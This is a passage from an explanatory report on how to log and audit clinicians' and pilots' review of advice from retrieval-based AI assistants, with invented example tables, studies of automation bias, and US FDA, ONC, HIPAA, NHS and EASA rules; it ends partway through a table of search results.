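An entry that says "accepted" shows that someone using a particular account pressed a button at a particular time. It does not show that this person read the advice, checked it or agreed with it. In this invented example, an assistant recommends a dose and four doctors accept it:

| What the doctor did | Button | Time on screen | Source opened | Doctor's own answer beforehand |
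|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had already chosen the same dose | Accepted | 4 seconds | No | Same dose |
| Trusted the advice | Accepted | 4 seconds | No | Different dose |
| Read the guideline and was persuaded | Accepted | 95 seconds | Yes | Different dose |
| Opened the guideline, answered the phone, then trusted the advice | Accepted | 95 seconds | Yes | Different dose |

If the log records only the button press, all four entries look the same. Recording the time and whether the doctor opened the source distinguishes the first two doctors from the last two. Recording the doctor's own answer distinguishes the first from the second, but nothing in the log distinguishes the third from the fourth.

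**Time** is the easiest of these fields to collect and probably the weakest evidence of review. A very short time rules out a careful reading of a long guideline, but an experienced doctor may need only a few seconds to recognise a standard dose. In Korom and colleagues' study, visits with AI Consult took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many alerts. This suggests that officers were responding to the alerts, but it does not show what they did in any one visit. If managers set a minimum time, staff can meet it by leaving the window open without reading the advice.

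Records of which sources a doctor opened are better evidence, because a doctor who never opened the guideline in the system cannot have checked the advice against it there. The doctor may still have known the guideline by heart or used a printed copy. Opening a source also does not guarantee a good check. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians had to rate every cited passage, yet they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

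Clinicians make some checks away from the screen. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred an infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. The decisive check was listening to the infant's chest, which a log of clicks would not record.

Edits mean different things in different tools. With a drafting tool such as the hypothetical NoteAssist, an unchanged text means the clinician accepted the draft. AI Consult comments on a note the officer has already written, so an unchanged note means the officer did not act on the advice. An edit may also introduce an error, as when officers added a harmful recommendation to their notes. An operator therefore needs to keep the text from before and after the advice, which means storing more patient data. Counting edits alone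 would encourage staff to change a few words just to raise the count.

**The clinician's judgement before seeing the advice** is the most informative field, because without it nobody can tell whether the clinician agreed with the advice or deferred to it. Asking for this judgement first need not reduce the tool's benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the clinician's opinion. Filling in the field takes time, though, and a busy doctor may enter a guess. AI Consult avoids the extra work because the officer's notes already contain a diagnosis and a plan when the model reads them. A hospital with a RAG assistant could ask for a first answer only in a random sample of cases.

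The log should also preserve the screen the clinician saw, because the format of advice can affect how often it misleads clinicians. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when they came as a list of possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate readings.

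### Records as surveillance

These fields also record how staff work, minute by minute. Penda's managers could see the inputs, alerts and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, and they coached officers using each officer's rate of alerts left in red. This seems to have helped most officers, but the rates of those who left the most alerts in red got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these officers had disengaged.

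Clinicians also score better on a left-in-red rate when they follow the advice. In the randomised trial, which used no incentives to promote uptake, about 4% of the red alerts the panel reviewed contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. An officer who correctly overrode such an alert would score worse on Penda's measure than one who followed it.

Scoring each clinician on resisting wrong advice would be fairer in principle, but it needs far more data. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was right and the assistant wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions, or about one per physician. At that rate, a hospital would need around 1,500 decisions with known right answers to collect 100 such cases, which is feasible for a department but not for one doctor. It seems sensible to measure review with pooled data and open an individual's detailed record only when investigating an incident. Training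 cases with planted errors, like those in the Pakistani trials, would measure resistance more quickly and without watching anyone treat patients.

### How much review catches

Human review still has some value. With CORA, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they kept their answer in nearly two thirds of cases. In Pakistan, physicians still seem to have made the correct diagnosis in most of the cases with wrong advice, although some may not have consulted the advice.

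A trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations provides weaker support. A program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the model's text. But the notes would also have been similar if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show that anyone caught an error.

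Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, not a language model. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

A safety case can rely on clinicians to catch some errors, but it needs a measured rate for the particular tool and staff. Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, all of which the clinician would have got right without it. If clinicians reject 65% of that advice, they follow it for about 18 patients in 1,000. If the wrong answers come with convincing citations and clinicians reject only 35%, the number rises to about 33. The acceptance log could look much the same at either rate, because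 most of its entries would come from the 95% of cases in which the advice was right.

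## US and UK rules for clinical decision support

In the United States, whether software that advises clinicians is a medical device depends partly on whether they can check its advice. If it is a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. In its standards, England's health service expects the supplier and the hospital each to assess the clinical risks and write a safety case, whether or not the software is a device.

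### The four criteria in US law

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, decision-support software is outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies them, with dozens of examples. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can take another approach that satisfies the statute.

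| Criterion | What it requires | How it applies to a hospital's guideline assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excluded inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace | It can use a single glucose result from the patient's record, but not a stream of readings from a continuous monitor |
| 2. Permitted inputs | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient details or clinical guidelines | Recognised guidelines qualify |
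| 3. Output | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatment options qualifies, but advice to patients does not |
| 4. Review | It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | This depends on what the assistant shows with its answer |

The fourth criterion matters most for a retrieval-based assistant. It depends on whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, not on whether they do so. The finding that trained physicians often follow wrong advice would therefore probably not make an assistant a device, but it weakens the reason for exempting it.

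### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA used to interpret the third criterion strictly. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), software that gave a prioritised list of treatments could meet the criterion, but software that gave one specific recommendation was a device. The agency was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and thought clinicians were more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. Software for urgent decisions also failed the criterion because clinicians would have too little time to think.

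Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no clear basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January.

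Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy without a change in the law.

The FDA's examples suggest it will apply the policy generously. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose between several suitable antibiotics, so it is unclear how a developer would show that only one was appropriate. Showing this is even harder for a guideline assistant that accepts any question, because the developer cannot check each answer in advance. Listing the reasonable options,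 with the passages that support each, would avoid the problem.

The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for enforcement discretion, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't. A sepsis alarm also remains a device. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some 24-hour predictions might pass. The decision depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

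A guideline assistant may receive urgent and non-urgent questions through the same text box. One doctor may ask about long-term cholesterol treatment, and another how much fluid to give a patient who may have sepsis. The developer could state that the product is not for urgent decisions, but the hospital would need the query log to check whether clinicians respect that limit.

### Whether the assistant has shown its basis

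The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software in plain language, including its intended users and patients, the information it needs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show relevant details about the individual patient and point out missing information. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

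At the March briefing, the FDA said that software using a language model may meet the criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency did not say how much of the model's working the professional must be able to see.

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant which blood thinner to give a patient with an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function. The assistant recommends drug A and shows three guideline passages. One recommends drug A for most patients, another recommends drug B when kidney function is poor, and the third states that there is little evidence for patients over 80. The assistant does not show how it weighed the passages.

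The developer could argue that the basis is the clinical evidence. The doctor can read all three passages, compare them with the patient's details and reject drug A without knowing how the model produced the recommendation. The statute requires an opportunity to review the basis for the recommendation and does not mention the software's internal calculations. The FDA also accepts a summary of the general approach and lists AI techniques as one such approach. In one of its examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure from clinical guidelines is not a device.

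In that example, however, the software also describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment. The FDA writes that a clear understanding of how the software applied its logic to the patient helps clinicians. This supports a broader interpretation of the basis, which includes the step from the evidence to the recommendation. If the assistant recommended drug A because it failed to account for the patient's kidney function, a clinician could not tell that from the three passages.

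Two of the FDA's examples of devices support the broader interpretation. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because it does not show the key variables that influenced its recommendations. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails it partly because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient. But the mammogram software also does not adequately disclose its inputs or the details of its validation data, and the depression software does not provide the full study reports. The examples therefore do not establish that hiding the weighing alone would make the software a device.

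The narrower interpretation seems sound when a passage directly answers the question. For example, if the guideline gives one dose for the patient's age and weight, the doctor can fully check the advice by reading the guideline. The broader interpretation is more convincing in the blood thinner case because the passages conflict, and the choice between them is the part of the advice that most needs checking.

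If the assistant generated an explanation of the choice, it might sound sensible but not describe how the model actually weighed the evidence. It would be safer for ordinary software to display the kidney result next to the guideline's threshold and flag that one passage prefers drug B. The doctor could then check the choice without relying on the model's explanation.

Showing only the passages would leave out other information the FDA recommends, such as validation results and the date or version of each guideline. The agency also warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the most relevant information first. It may ask for usability tests if it doubts that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but it has not specified what those tests should involve. A useful test would give clinicians some wrong recommendations and measure how many they catch.

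### What the FDA requires for a device

If the assistant is a device and the FDA enforces the rules, the evidence the manufacturer needs depends on the product's risk. For many moderate-risk products, the manufacturer must get clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The highest-risk products need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

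The FDA's general 2023 guidance on premarket submissions for software recommends including a description of the product, a risk assessment, the software's requirements and design, test results, a version history and a list of known faults. For a guideline assistant, the tests would sensibly cover both the search and the written advice, including questions about recently changed guidelines. None of these documents would explain how the model computed a particular answer. The FDA can still clear or approve a product whose internal workings nobody fully understands if the evidence of its performance is good enough.

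Device status also matters after the product is on sale, because manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. To decide whether a wrong recommendation contributed to an injury, they would need to know what the assistant had recommended, and an audit trail is the obvious source for that information.

### The information label that HTI-5 removes

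Another US rule, HTI-1, added requirements on the information available to users of predictive tools supplied with certified electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the voluntary certification programme, published the rule in January 2024. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the certification requirements affect most of the market.

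From January 2025, developers had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", or facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarises them. They cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
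- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. HTI-1 defined predictive tools broadly enough to include a language model that recommends treatment. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers had to supply the attributes for tools they supplied as part of certified software. An assistant that a hospital bought separately could therefore fall outside this requirement.

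ONC compared the attributes to a "model card", a short document describing an AI model. They would help a hospital choose between assistants, but they describe a tool in general. In the blood thinner case, they might show that the developer had tested the assistant on few patients with poor kidney function, but they would not show which passages the assistant retrieved or why it recommended drug A.

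In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement in a rule called HTI-5. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation. The requirement had been in effect for less than a year, which is a short time to demonstrate usefulness. Plausibly, few clinicians read 31 facts about a tool during a visit, but the people who buy and monitor software for a hospital have more reason to read them.

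ONC's final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, is much narrower than the proposal, as Landi (2026) notes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removed 14 and revised seven. The rule also removed the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

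The removal had not taken effect by early December. Most of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and a few amendments follow on 1 January 2027. Once the removal takes effect, a hospital that wants the information will have to negotiate for it. Some developers will still have a reason to publish much of it, because the FDA recommends similar disclosures for software that relies on the fourth criterion to stay outside device regulation.

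### What HIPAA audit controls record

US hospitals already keep logs under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patient data. Section 164.312(b) of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. A hospital might use these logs to check whether an employee looked at a neighbour's medical record.

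These logs have a different purpose from an audit trail of advice, although one system could produce both. For the blood thinner question, they might contain the following invented entries:

| Question for an investigator | Access log | Audit trail of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who was involved? | Dr Lee opened the patient's record at 10:14 | Dr Lee asked the assistant a question at 10:15 |
| What did the assistant read? | Its account opened the kidney results at 10:15 | The prompt contained the latest kidney result and three guideline passages |
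| Which versions were running? | Not recorded | Guideline index 64, prompt template 9 and the model release |
| What did it recommend? | Not recorded | Drug A, citing the first passage |
| What happened next? | Dr Lee changed the medication list at 10:19 | Dr Lee accepted the advice at 10:18 |

A hospital could meet the HIPAA requirement with the access log and still be unable to reconstruct the recommendation. If clinicians only ask general questions and the assistant never handles patient data, the requirement does not apply.

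If a separate team keeps the access log, an investigator can still compare it with the audit trail to find events missing from the trail.

### England's clinical safety standards

The English standards begin with the harm that software could cause. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. They date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. A care organisation must assess and manage the risks of using the software in its own setting, and also appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer is a named, registered clinician who takes responsibility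 for the safety work.

The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. A hazard log lists what could go wrong and what the organisation is doing about it, whereas an audit trail records what happened. For some products that NHS England assesses centrally, its *Clinical Safety* page also requires version control or timestamps in the hazard log so that reviewers can follow changes. The safety case report uses the log as part of its evidence.

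Health and care bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, which leaves some room to depart from them for good reason, although NHS England calls them mandatory. Changes to the law since July 2025 allow future versions of the standards to require full compliance, and a further change in February 2026 allows such requirements to cover IT suppliers.

NHS England is revising both standards and held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It acknowledges that the current versions do not adequately address the risks of AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all supported mandatory requirements. They also identified gaps in AI governance and in monitoring after deployment, and considered compliance checks insufficient. A hospital can therefore have a complete set of safety documents with little information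 about whether a language model's advice changes over time.

Device regulation is separate, and in the UK it falls to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which set out its position on language models in 2023. It said that a general-purpose model sold without medical claims is unlikely to be a device, but one that a developer adapts or promotes for a medical purpose probably is. NHS England applied similar reasoning in its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn consultations into notes. It considers a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation likely to be a device, and expects the organisation using it to complete the DCB0160 safety work. An assistant that recommends treatment seems at least as likely to count as a device, even if it shows its sources.

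### A hazard-log entry for an outdated guideline

Suppose a new edition of a guideline lowers the maximum dose of a blood thinner for patients with poor kidney function. A hospital adds it to the assistant's index but leaves the old edition there. An entry for this hazard might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant presents a withdrawn guideline as current |
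| Cause | Staff add a new edition without removing the old one, and the search ranks both about equally |
| Harm | A patient receives too high a dose and has a serious or fatal bleed |
| Controls | The search can use only editions on the hospital's approved list; each answer shows the edition's date |
| Evidence | In 50 tests with a withdrawn edition planted in the index, the filter blocked it every time; the audit trail allows a weekly count of any withdrawn passages retrieved |
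| Remaining risk | The filter may fail in cases the tests did not cover, or the approved list may be out of date |
| Responsible person | Clinical safety officer, with a review after three months |

The safety officer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a rough calculation can help. Suppose that, without the filter, the assistant would recommend 100 wrong doses a year because of old editions. Suppose also that clinicians reject 35% of them, about the rate in the CORA experiment when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. Clinicians would then follow the other 65.

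As with matching reruns, 50 successful tests rule out only a failure rate above about 6%. A cautious estimate of the number of wrong doses that clinicians would follow each year is therefore

$$100 \times 0.06 \times 0.65 \approx 4$$

A hospital might reasonably consider four patients too many for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, even though not all of them would be harmed. Passing 300 tests would lower the plausible failure rate to about 1% and the estimate to less than one patient a year. The extra tests would give the hospital better grounds for using the assistant without making it any safer.

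If someone forgot to update the approved list, the filter would let the old edition through every time, and more tests of the filter would not help. The only other control in the entry would be the date shown with the answer, which works only if the doctor notices it and knows that a newer edition exists. The hospital could add a control by having a second person compare the list with the publishers' websites each month.

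Both organisations need to deal with this hazard. The manufacturer can build and test the filter, but only the hospital knows which guidelines it has approved and who maintains the list of them. If the manufacturer's safety case relies on the list being accurate, the hospital's safety case has to show that someone keeps it accurate. Otherwise both safety cases could appear complete while nobody maintained the list.

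### Comparing the two approaches

US device requirements depend heavily on how the product is classified. If the blood thinner assistant meets the four criteria, the developer does not have to show the FDA how often its advice is wrong. The hospital may still test the assistant, and a patient may still sue, but no federal device rule requires a safety case. The English standards apply whether or not the product is a device and cover the hospital as well as the manufacturer, so they should be better at catching problems that arise in use, such as a guideline list that nobody updates.

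The US test is more precise about what the clinician should be able to see. A hazard log might list "clinician reviews the advice" as a control without specifying what information the review needs. An English safety officer could use the FDA's recommendations as a checklist for testing that control. A US hospital could also write a hazard log for software that the FDA does not regulate, although no device rule would require one.

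Neither approach requires anyone to explain the model's computation. In the United States, the clinician's independent review is supposed to make up for the missing explanation, so the exemption is only as safe as that review. In England, the safety case can combine review with other controls, such as the edition filter, and can include measured failure rates for each. The English approach seems better for a model that nobody can fully explain, provided someone checks the safety case against what happens in use. The English focus groups doubted that current compliance checks were strong enough to ensure this.

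## EASA's recording requirements applied to cockpit and drone assistants

A pilot on final approach with two failed hydraulic pumps can't take a few minutes to read the guideline behind a recommendation, as a doctor often can. Regulators therefore want strong evidence that cockpit software works before anyone flies with it. Developers of conventional software provide that evidence by following DO-178C, an industry standard that EASA and the FAA enforce through certification.

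### Why conventional software assurance does not fit a language model

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that DO-178C has five levels of rigour, depending on how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, the developer must link each system requirement to two layers of more detailed requirements, then to the source code and the tests. An invented fuel warning shows how this works:

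| Layer | Invented content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew if the fuel in the two wing tanks differs by more than 1,500 kg |
| High-level software requirement | Compare the tanks once a second and raise the alert after ten seconds above 1,500 kg |
| Low-level software requirement | Add 1 to a counter for each second above 1,500 kg, reset it otherwise, and set the alert at 10 |
| Source code | The dozen lines that do this |
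| Tests | A difference of 1,499 kg for a minute gives no alert; 1,501 kg for ten seconds gives one |

An engineer can follow the links down to check that every requirement has code and a test, and up to check that all code has a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against certification even if it works correctly.

Now suppose the requirement is to advise the crew where to land if fuel is leaking, and a language model writes the advice. The code that runs the model does the same kind of arithmetic whatever the question, and the advice depends on billions of weights set during training, none of which has its own written requirement. Engineers can still test the model on sample emergencies, but no short piece of code shows that an untested emergency will follow the same path as a tested one. Zietsman quotes a study by EASA and the company Daedalean that calls the link between requirements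 and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

Zietsman also points to random sampling, which makes a model's answers vary. This seems a smaller obstacle than the lack of traceability. Suzuki's document-assessment pipeline gave byte-identical output on every repeat, but an engineer still could not have traced one of its assessments back through the weights to a requirement.

Much of a retrieval-based assistant is ordinary software. The code that reads the fuel sensors, selects the manual revision and assembles the prompt could go through DO-178C in the usual way, so only the language model and the embedding model would need a different approach. Zietsman also suggests applying traceability to the written instructions a model receives. Each instruction would be documented with a way to check it and the conditions for checking it again, such as a large update to the search index.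 The paper promotes Zietsman's own framework for such documents, and a model may not follow an instruction even if it is well structured. But with this approach, developers would at least have to ask which test covers each line of the prompt.

### What EASA wants a system to record

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance on what it expects future rules to require of developers. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which help a person who makes and carries out the decision, and Level 2 systems, which can act under a person's oversight. An assistant that only gives advice is Level 1.

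Instead of tracing code, EASA proposes "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the training data were suitable and that the model performs well on cases it has not seen. It accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box". For aircraft systems, it would initially accept machine learning only in parts below the two highest levels of criticality, because it has little experience of such systems in operation and does not yet have ways for developers to show that they meet some of the objectives at those levels. The paper left language models to later issues, so applying its objectives to them takes some interpretation. The most relevant ones would look roughly like this for an assistant that advises on fuel problems:

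| Objective | What the developer should provide | Possible form in the fuel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | A score shown beside the advice |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs are within the conditions the system was designed for | An alert if the index lacks this aircraft's current manual |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs are within performance limits | Ordinary software confirms that a suggested runway is long enough |
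| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays at the specified level | The assistant withholds advice when the score is too low |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of the last three checks | A log entry for every alert and every withheld answer |
| EXP-09 | Means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user | The audit trail |

The confidence score is the hardest of these to supply. A model can write that it is 95% sure, but Immordino and colleagues note that such statements are often a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, and that measures based on token probabilities are a better warning of error. Even those probabilities measure how likely the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the advice is to be right. The input check is easy for an altitude or a fuel quantity, which can be compared with a range, but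 much harder for a question typed in a pilot's own words.

For EXP-09, EASA distinguishes three uses of the recorded data. An airline would use it to monitor whether its crews use the system safely, as many airlines already do with routine flight data. The developer would use it to check whether the system still performs as expected, for example by looking for inputs that have drifted from those it was designed for. Accident investigators would use it, with other recordings, to reconstruct what happened. Only accident investigation calls for a crash-protected recorder, and only if the system is on board the aircraft.

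EASA also describes how a developer might comply. Recording should start automatically before or when the system starts working. Data used for monitoring should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and allow people to study long-term trends. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, see when communication between the system and its user broke down, and identify any relevant unexpected behaviour. This may require recordings of voices, or images of what the user did at the workstation. EASA adds that a dedicated recorder is often preferable to having the AI system record itself, which fits Zhao's finding that an agent's own log can omit events that an outside log records.

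### What has changed since Issue 02

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. The *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* base the work on Issue 02 and list the regulations the task may amend, including those on air operations, drones and maintenance. EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out general specifications for Levels 1 and 2, in response to the EU's AI Act.

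EASA says organisations will have to keep "traceable records to support oversight, investigations, and continuous safety improvement", according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's proposal also bars certified systems from learning while in operation, so a model would change only through documented updates. This would make it easier to establish later which version gave a piece of advice.

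The proposal requires systems to provide explanations to their users, but it offers little to developers of language-model assistants. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone pilots, reports that the proposal excludes "hybrid AI with high safety impact" and leaves generative AI for later. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI. A language-model assistant whose mistakes could seriously endanger a flight therefore seems to fall outside the proposal.

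EASA (2026) announced that Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can act with no person present. The announcement mentions no change to recording. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, says that Issue 03 also covers language models, including off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on how critical their task can be. According to the essay, EASA treats a precise description of the conditions a system can handle as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer of a cockpit assistant would have to show that a piece of advice fell within those conditions, since nobody can show which requirement produced it.

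None of this was in force by September 2026. Comments on the NPA had closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses or the second NPA. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the second NPA will apply the general specifications to individual parts of aviation.

The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In slides for an FAA exchange meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. According to Zietsman, it requires tracing data and model versions instead of code, and sets statistical limits on performance instead of requiring exact behaviour. The FAA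 already relies on an industry standard for conventional software, so it may well do the same with ARP6983, but manufacturers cannot plan around the standard while it is still a draft.

### LeRAAT and an invented fuel leak

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Stanford University that advises pilots in a flight simulator. The prototype stays in the background until the pilot asks a question or the simulated Airbus A320neo raises a master warning or caution. The prototype then sends flight data and the aircraft's warning messages to a relay server. The server searches the manuals, takes the ten best-matching passages, adds the runways and weather at nearby airports, and passes everything to GPT-4o. It also keeps the earlier conversation, so the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

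Three professional pilots flew two scenarios. In one, the pilot noticed a fuel imbalance on the way from Miami to San Francisco, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on approach to Seattle in bad weather. The assistant recommended landing despite weaker brakes and controls, because more systems were likely to fail if the flight continued. All three pilots valued its ability to compare nearby airports. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster, but this doesn't show that their decisions were right, and three pilots are too few to show that the advice made them faster.

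The prototype has no accident recorder, and a simulator does not need one. A hypothetical version of the fuel scenario shows what a real recorder would have to store. The manual's procedure for balancing the tanks is to open a crossfeed valve between the two sides, but a separate warning prohibits opening it if fuel may be leaking. The assistant recommends opening the valve, the crew does so, and fuel from the intact side flows towards the leak.

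| What to record | Invented entry | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data and warnings | Left tank 3,100 kg, right tank 4,600 kg; total falling faster than the engines burn fuel | The model received data that pointed to a leak |
| The pilot's question | "Fuel imbalance. How do we fix it?" | The pilot did not mention a leak |
| Passages, including near misses | The balancing procedure ranked first; the leak warning ranked eleventh | The search missed the warning by one place |
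| Full prompt | All of the above, earlier messages and an instruction to be concise | Exactly what the model had to work with |
| Versions | Manual revision, index build, prompt template, model release | How to set up a rerun |
| Answer as displayed | "Open the crossfeed valve..."; page 1 of 2 on screen for nine seconds | The crew never opened the second page |
| Crew action | Valve opened 18 seconds after the answer; cockpit voices | The crew acted on the advice without discussing a leak |

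The fields are based on features of the LeRAAT prototype. It splits long answers into pages, so the text the pilot saw may differ from the text the model wrote. The model also has standing instructions to answer concisely. Zietsman's proposal would have required someone to name a test showing that concise answers still include warnings.

A developer could read EASA's provisions as excluding the third and fourth rows. The system's inputs are the flight data and the pilot's question, and its output is the answer, but the passages move between the search and the model inside the system. If the system gave dangerous advice from sound data, a recorder that captured only inputs and outputs would not show investigators whether the search or the model had failed, and those failures need different repairs. The broader wording of EXP-09, which covers whatever is necessary to explain the behaviour,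 supports recording the passages too, and future rules for retrieval-based systems should explicitly require it.

The passages take up too little storage to justify leaving them out of the recording. If each prompt contains about 12,000 characters of passages, as in the drone assistant, a hundred prompts on one flight would take up just over a megabyte.

Deciding where to keep the record is harder. LeRAAT's server and model can run on the ground, so part of the evidence would survive a crash without special protection, but several companies would hold it and their clocks might not match. The table's 18 seconds would be of little use if the server's clock were 15 seconds off. The pilots in the study also asked to speak instead of type. Speech recognition can get words wrong or invent them, so the recorder would then need both the audio and the transcript. The pilots wanted the assistant to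 receive official notices about hazards and closures as well. Until it does, it might recommend a closed runway, and investigators would have to notice that the prompt lacked the relevant notice.

The full table would show that the model received figures pointing to a leak, but not why its output did not reflect them. It also would not show whether the crew would have opened the valve anyway, since the paper checklist for an imbalance includes the same step.

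A log of pilots' questions also shows what they did not know. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that employers must not use pilots' operational data to punish them. Crews who fear a question might count against them may stop asking, which would make the assistant less useful and the record less complete.

### The drone-assessment assistant

The drone assistant of Immordino and colleagues is used at an office desk, where recording is much easier than in a cockpit. It helps drone operators and aviation authorities apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method used in Europe to judge how dangerous a planned drone flight is to people on the ground and other aircraft. It answers questions about the regulations and can suggest four initial classifications for a flight based on a few facts, such as the drone's weight and whether the pilot will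 keep it in sight.

For each answer, the system stores the full prompt, the ordered list of passages, the sources cited and, when available, the model's written reasoning. This covers most of the inputs and outputs that EASA asks for. The paper does not describe any record of what the assessor did with the answer, and it describes logs as optional for the question-answering tool. EASA would want logging to start automatically. The logs would also need to be kept long term, because an error in an assessment may not cause an accident until months later, when someone flies under the resulting approval.

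The researchers tested the search with questions that used the regulation's own terms, questions that used synonyms, and questions that were reworded more thoroughly.

| Wording of the question | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in top ten | Answer fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulation's terms | 100% | 100% | 50% |
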